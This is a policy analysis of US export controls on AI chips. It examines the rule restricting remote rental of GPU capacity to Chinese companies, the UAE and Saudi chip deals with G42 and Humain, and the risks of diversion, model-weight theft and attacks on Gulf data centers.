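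At theoretical peak speed, 758 H100s would need a little over four years to perform 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's cutoff for a frontier model. A model requiring a tenth as much computation would take about five months. A Chinese company that stays below the 758-H100 threshold therefore has too few chips to train a leading model in a useful time, but it can still train smaller models or run a finished one for many users.

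Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several provisions that make the threshold harder to avoid. An operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several connected buildings, because BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Operators also cannot avoid the control by putting the chips into foreign-made servers. US export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of US content, but this control does not.

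The rule also covers later changes of use. For example, a Malaysian operator that bought 5,000 H100s for local customers would need a license to rent them to a Chinese lab a year later, even if it acquired the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership of them.

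Data centers that were already providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that needs new chips every year or two, but much less serious for one that already has all the chips it wants.

The wording may reflect a limit of current export law, which covers the movement of goods, software and technology. BIS regulates chip rental indirectly, by treating a change in how someone uses a chip as a transfer of the chip. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January 2026, would put the policy on firmer legal ground by letting BIS control remote access directly.

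The second main part of the rule requires a license to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Shipments to companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if regular reports are filed (monthly, according to Stan). The exemption does not cover the rule on remote access. A US cloud company could therefore equip a data center in Johor without a license, but would need one if it planned to rent more than the threshold to Chinese customers.

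A Chinese lab renting chips inside the United States appears to fall outside both parts, because those chips never leave the country. The US government would at least have direct authority over the operator.

BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system. The Business Times reports that Malaysia plans to put its data centers on alert over companies on US blacklists.

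### Four cases under three sets of rules

The table shows how the law changed for four hypothetical cases in Malaysia. The operator is a local company with no Chinese or US parent, and the shopping site rents its chips from that operator.

| | June 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese subsidiary buys H100s | License required, though some exporters doubted it | License required | License required |
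| Operator rents 500 H100s to a Chinese lab | No license | No license | No license for the rental, but new chips need one |
| Operator rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese lab | No license | No license | License required; existing services have until February 17, 2027 |
| Chinese shopping site runs recommendations | No license | No license | No license for the rental, but new chips need one |

As BIS understands it, the law on the subsidiary's new purchases was the same throughout, but the risk of ignoring it changed. By December 2026 a seller also needed a license because the chips were going to Malaysia. A subsidiary that bought more than 758 H100s in 2025 may now have a further problem, because the May guidance let it keep using them only until further notice. The 90-day deadline appears to be that notice for large sites, although BIS could make this clearer.

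The 500 rented H100s have a TPP of 7.9 million, about two-thirds of the threshold. If the operator rents another 300 to a second Chinese lab, the total rises to 12.7 million. Summaries of the rule differ on whether that would exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes a threshold for computing power provided to Chinese "companies", while Wiley Rein describes one for power provided to "an entity". A cautious operator would count both labs' chips toward the same threshold.

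A lab could also rent 500 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, giving it 5,000 chips without any one operator crossing the threshold. This would work well for running a finished model, since each site can serve users on its own, but badly for training a large one. Training requires the chips to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites for that purpose could make them count as linked data centers.

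The rules changed most for the rental of 5,000 H100s, which amounts to 79 million TPP, more than six times the threshold. It required no license until November 2026. Operators with older contracts of this kind may still face some legal risk, because the new rule includes claims about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. Morrison Foerster calls those claims "significant but contestable".

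The shopping site benefits from an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what products or posts to show people. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. That reasoning is fair but incomplete, because the companies that run the largest recommender systems also develop leading AI models. Alibaba, for example, is both an online retailer and a major model developer. The same chips can do both jobs, so an operator would have to look at what the customer is running to know whether the exemption still applies. The exemption covers only remote access, so the headquarters rule would apply in full if the shopping site bought the chips itself.

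### The dispute over rented computing power

Defenders of rental point out that rented chips, unlike smuggled ones, stay where someone can watch them and switch them off. Moonshot's Indonesian deal, which collapsed within days of the rule's release, supports the point about switching them off.

The claim that rentals can be monitored is weaker. An operator can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but it may not know what the customer is training, or who is behind a company that rents on someone else's behalf. Before November 2026, operators also had no general duty to tell BIS about their Chinese customers, and the US government had mostly not arranged for anyone to monitor rentals.

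The other main argument for rental is revenue. At the late November price, 5,000 B300s would earn about $315 million a year in rent, but most of that goes to the data center's owner, who in Southeast Asia is often not American. Nvidia gains from the original sale of the chips, so its losses under the new rule depend on whether the operators can find other customers. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers have begun approaching US clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the B300's rental price fell 7% between the end of October and the second half of November. That drop does not suggest a collapse in demand, but it is too early to tell much from it.

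Critics of rental point out that a training run produces the same model whether the developer owns the chips or rents them. This limits the value of being able to cut a customer off, because an operator can stop the next training run but cannot take back a model that the customer has already trained and copied to its own computers.

Rented chips seem to have mattered a great deal to Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers. Cornelißen cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. The company usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a November 26 Reuters report carried by The Business Times.

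That figure is uncertain because it is a forecast from anonymous sources and assumes a complete cutoff, whereas the rule allows rental below the threshold and lets BIS grant licenses above it. Chinese developers also face constraints other than chips. Z.ai, another Chinese company, is late with its GLM-5.5 model partly because US companies have become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). One of the report's sources expects the new rule to delay GLM-5.5 further, possibly into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

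Despite those doubts, the case for treating large rentals like purchases is stronger than the case against it. Doubling the release interval is a large effect. The main safeguard of rental is the ability to cut customers off, which helps little if the government waits until the important models exist.

Enforcing the rule will be harder outside the five listed countries. In early November, before BIS released the rule, Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips in European data centers, according to Hess (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* that the company mainly wanted to run finished models there but also asked about clusters for training. The threshold also applies in Europe, but most European buyers still don't need a license to receive chips,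 so BIS may learn of a large Chinese customer only if the seller or the data center reports it.

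## The Gulf deals: can G42 and Humain be trusted with the chips?

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is among the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 for a higher than normal risk of diversion, though both plan very large data centers. The main local buyer in the UAE is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate with a cloud subsidiary, Core42. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president (Semafor, *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025). G42's Saudi counterpart is Humain, a state-backed company launched in May 2025.

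### Chips announced, licensed and delivered

In 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42. The Biden administration supported the partnership, according to Chavez. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says G42 hoped to build 10 to 100 times the data center capacity in that agreement.

The larger deals came in May 2025, when President Trump visited the Gulf. US and UAE officials announced that G42 would build a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi with several US companies, according to Akin Gump's *G42 and OpenAI to Help UAE* (2025). The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. OpenAI is to be its anchor tenant and co-operator, and the cluster was planned to begin operating in 2026, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025).

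The announcements did not include export licenses, which both countries had needed since 2023. In October 2025 the US government approved chips for the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle. In November it licensed G42 and Humain to receive up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each. The table compares those licenses with what the two companies wanted and received, using figures from *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, Just Security, 2026).

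| | Sought or announced | Licensed, November 2025 | Delivered before the July 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 | A "first batch" of unstated size |
| Humain | 600,000 chips over three years | Up to 35,000 | At least some, in December 2025 |

Just Security estimates that 35,000 of these chips fill a 100-megawatt data center. At that ratio, Stargate UAE would hold about 350,000 chips and the whole campus about 1.75 million, so G42's license for 35,000 covered 2% of the campus. The license was still large compared with the earlier AI Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap, which was the equivalent of 50,000 H100s for an entire country over three years. If each chip is at least as powerful as a B200, G42's 35,000 equal at least about 80,000 H100s.

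Deliveries also fell well short of forecasts. *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, had forecast that G42 alone would order hundreds of thousands of chips for 2026. The Commerce Department reportedly held back approvals until the UAE acted on its promises to invest in the United States, and the State Department hinted at worries about sensitive technology. Because deliveries have been limited, the Gulf companies' clean record so far is weak evidence of how they will behave with a million chips.

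### The rule of July 10, 2026

BIS then dropped the license requirement for selected buyers in the UAE. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the following can now receive AI chips without a license:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

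The company receiving the chips and every end user must be on the list, so G42 cannot use its approval to import chips for an unlisted company. Other companies can ask to join, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide. BIS also said it would look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor. BIS expects to receive only about 50 fewer license applications a year across all the goods the rule covers, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

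The approval of G42 and Core42 is temporary. BIS says they must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the date as April 10. But the date in the list itself, supplement no. 8 to part 740 of the export regulations, is April 6, and it was still April 6 in the codified version on CustomsMobile in late August. Under the supplement, the approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Read literally, the supplement would require BIS to give notice to keep the approval in force even if both had become US companies by then.

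BIS does not explain what would make G42 a US company. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that US investors would own most of it, which would give Washington more oversight. Moving only its legal headquarters would matter much less, because the data centers and the people running them would still be in Abu Dhabi.

Saudi Arabia got none of this. Humain still needs licenses, and BIS can attach conditions to them. The Saudi university KAUST, for example, designed the security of its Shaheen III supercomputer around the terms of its export license, and the Commerce Department approved an outside security consultant for the project. That consultant, the professional services firm Alvarez & Marsal, describes the project and discloses its role in *Verifying the Stack* (2026). Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the UAE's terms.

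BIS justified the July rule by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its status as a US defense partner and its own trade controls. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also points to the UAE's growing role in US strategy toward Iran and to revenue for US technology companies.

Just Security raises another possible influence. Before the November 2025 licenses, Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, paid $500 million for a share of a crypto company that the Trump family had started with the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. This is at least an apparent conflict of interest, but it does not show that the investment bought the licenses. The article says only that the financial ties "may also have helped", and gives the stalled investments and the Iran war as the likely official motives. The small size of the November license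 is also hard to reconcile with a simple exchange of money for licenses, although the July rule gave G42 nearly everything it had asked for.

### The arguments for selling to the Gulf

Supporters of the deals say that the chips would be hard to smuggle out. The 35,000 chips covered by a license would fill about 490 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, each weighing more than a ton. An inspector could count the racks in a day, and G42 would struggle to explain a missing row. This is a good argument about smuggling, as long as the machines are real, but it does not address renting out the chips' computing power. Five racks, or about 1% of the total, would provide roughly as much computing power as the November rule lets an operator offer Chinese companies without a license.

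Another argument is that the Gulf companies have too much to lose by cheating. They need new US chips every year or two, and Washington could cut them off. Even the alternatives to Nvidia that G42 has cultivated (AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm) are American. SemiAnalysis argues that the deals will deepen this dependence, but only if Washington enforces tight security rules. The threat of a cutoff may also be less believable once OpenAI and Microsoft depend on data centers in Abu Dhabi, because stopping G42's supplies could hurt them too. The July rule weakened the threat by removing BIS's chance to refuse each shipment, though the April 2027 deadline restores some of that leverage.

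US companies will also run much of the capacity, which helps with enforcement because US courts can reach them easily. But until November 2026, American cloud companies could generally rent chips abroad to Chinese customers as lawfully as anyone else. The July rule also doesn't reserve any of the UAE's chips for American operators, and G42 can buy as many as it can afford.

The last major argument is that if Washington refuses to sell, the Gulf will buy from China's Huawei. CSIS describes significant pressure from China to strengthen its technological influence in the region. Alvarez & Marsal reports that in April 2026 Huawei extended an AI model rental service to nine more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Huawei has also deployed about 300 of its Atlas 900 A3 systems.

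Those figures are less alarming than they sound. Each Atlas 900 A3 holds 384 chips, so 300 of them contain about 115,000. G42 wanted nearly that many Nvidia chips every year, and Huawei's are weaker. Chinese developers would hardly pay to smuggle Nvidia chips or rent them abroad if Huawei could meet demand at home. Renting out models over the internet takes far fewer chips than equipping a 5-gigawatt campus. Huawei could win some Gulf business, particularly in a few years, but in 2026 it could not have met G42's and Humain's demand. Washington could therefore insist on strict conditions without losing them as customers.

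### G42's Chinese ties and its compliance system

G42 used to own stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, TikTok's parent. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had allegedly given Huawei technology that China's military later used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The foundation's author supports chip controls on China and wrote the piece after a trip to the UAE sponsored by the UAE embassy.

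G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, according to Semafor. The reported transfer to Huawei came before that, so it is better evidence of the company's past judgment than of its present conduct. Still, the break is hard to verify, and G42 does not control the UAE's wider relationship with China, which US intelligence agencies continued to warn about.

G42 has responded to these doubts with a set of security controls for its US chips, which it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. G42 told Semafor that the data centers use only Western hardware and that their servers are physically separate from the cooling systems and security cameras, which hackers might otherwise use to get in. G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work there. It also monitors computing activity for signs that a customer is training a model large enough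 to be a security concern.

Some of these measures address the rental problem. Customer screening could catch a Chinese company, and monitoring could catch a large training run by a customer who claimed to need only a few chips. Neither is certain to work against a customer that hides its ownership and only runs already trained models, because running them looks much like any other business use.

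G42 announced other parts of the system while they were still plans. It said it "intends to deploy" cryptographic tracking of how customers use its chips, and that a new framework would verify the chips' location. In April 2026 the US State Department called the basic system "already operational", but said G42 and its US partners were still "exploring" a shared picture of its operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

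It is harder to establish who checks the system. G42 said in a press release carried by Medianet (2025) that the system was approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. Alvarez & Marsal call it "US government-validated", but disclose that their team helped design and implement it while at another firm. They also cite the AI models G42 has built under the system as evidence that it works. Those models show that the controls allow serious computing, but not that they would stop a determined intruder or a Chinese customer hiding its identity. An independent audit with access to the customer records would be much better evidence.

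Under the 2025 licenses, G42 had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Just Security says those conditions no longer apply to chips G42 receives without a license. G42 has strong commercial reasons to keep its controls, especially before April 2027, but BIS has less power to insist on them. Humain still needs licenses, so it now faces closer US supervision than G42, whose Chinese ties caused much of the concern.

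### Can G42 rent chips to Chinese companies?

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy claim in Just Security that the July rule removed limits on China's remote access to data centers in the UAE. They reason that those limits were conditions of export licenses, and that the licenses no longer apply.

BIS states in the Federal Register that approval under the July rule does not override part 744 of the export regulations, which requires licenses for certain users and uses, such as blacklisted companies and weapons programs. But in July nothing in part 744 generally stopped a cloud company from renting chips to an ordinary Chinese business. The argument that such a customer was an "end user", and so had to be on the approved list, would have been shaky given BIS's long-standing view of rentals. The claim was therefore largely right about ordinary commercial rental when the three made it.

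The November rule changed the position for large rentals by adding a control on remote access that applies to data centers "wherever located". The Bureau of Industry and Security placed it in section 744.24, which is in the part that the July rule left in force, and the bureau's summary mentions no exemption for approved UAE companies. Together, the two rules appear to bind G42. Nvidia would need a license to supply a G42 data center that it knew would exceed the threshold for Chinese customers. G42 would need one if it later took on that much Chinese business, even if it had become a US company.

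So G42 was free of this limit for about four months. If it was already providing large-scale services to Chinese companies on November 19, the February 2027 deadline applies to it too. It may have had no such customers, given its break with Chinese firms.

Finding a violation would still be difficult. The November rule requires regular reports on chips sent without a license to US-owned data centers in Malaysia, but the July rule has no similar reporting duty for AI chips going to G42. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who can ask questions, but the officer would depend heavily on G42's own records to learn that a customer had a Chinese parent. Alvarez & Marsal, which favors more exports, complains that in chip sales generally, the US government cannot see far enough down the distribution chain to know who is using the chips. It proposes requiring operators and users to provide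 verifiable data on use and access. Requiring this data from G42 would do more against disguised rentals than counting the racks again.

### Stolen models and missile strikes

To serve users from Stargate UAE, OpenAI would have to keep working copies of its models there, and spies could try to steal the weights. This risk comes from the presence of American companies in Abu Dhabi and has little to do with G42's customers. The Cipher Brief's *Security Will Be a Critical Aspect of New AI Center* expects Russian intelligence services to take an interest in the campus, partly because a break-in would embarrass the United States. It also points to China's long engagement with the UAE through trade and technology.

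A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the operator limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the theft would take about nine days, and security staff would have a much better chance of noticing. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required such limits, but the November rule removed even the export classification for model weights, as Morrison Foerster note.

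G42's separation of servers from other equipment and its staff screening should help against theft, and OpenAI has a strong incentive to protect its own models. Encryption offers limited protection because a chip normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run it. Just Security argues that the July rule may make protection harder by reducing US visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. OpenAI could limit the damage from theft by keeping its most capable models in the United States and running only older ones in Abu Dhabi, but this would make the campus less useful to the company.

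Model weights could also be stolen in Texas, but the risk of missile attacks is more specific to the Gulf. During the war that followed US and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in Bahrain and the UAE. Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened Stargate UAE in a video. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March 2026 and were still down when Just Security published its article that summer. These attacks are not diversion, since a destroyed chip gives China no computing power, but they do weaken the case for putting important American computing capacity in the Gulf.

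The war has also hurt the economics of building data centers in the Gulf. Before it, developers in the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data center, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security modeled a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year. On those assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States, so fewer chips may reach the Gulf than the July rule allows. An attack could also make smuggling easier to hide, because an operator could report missing servers as destroyed and inspectors might be unable to verify the claim from the rubble.
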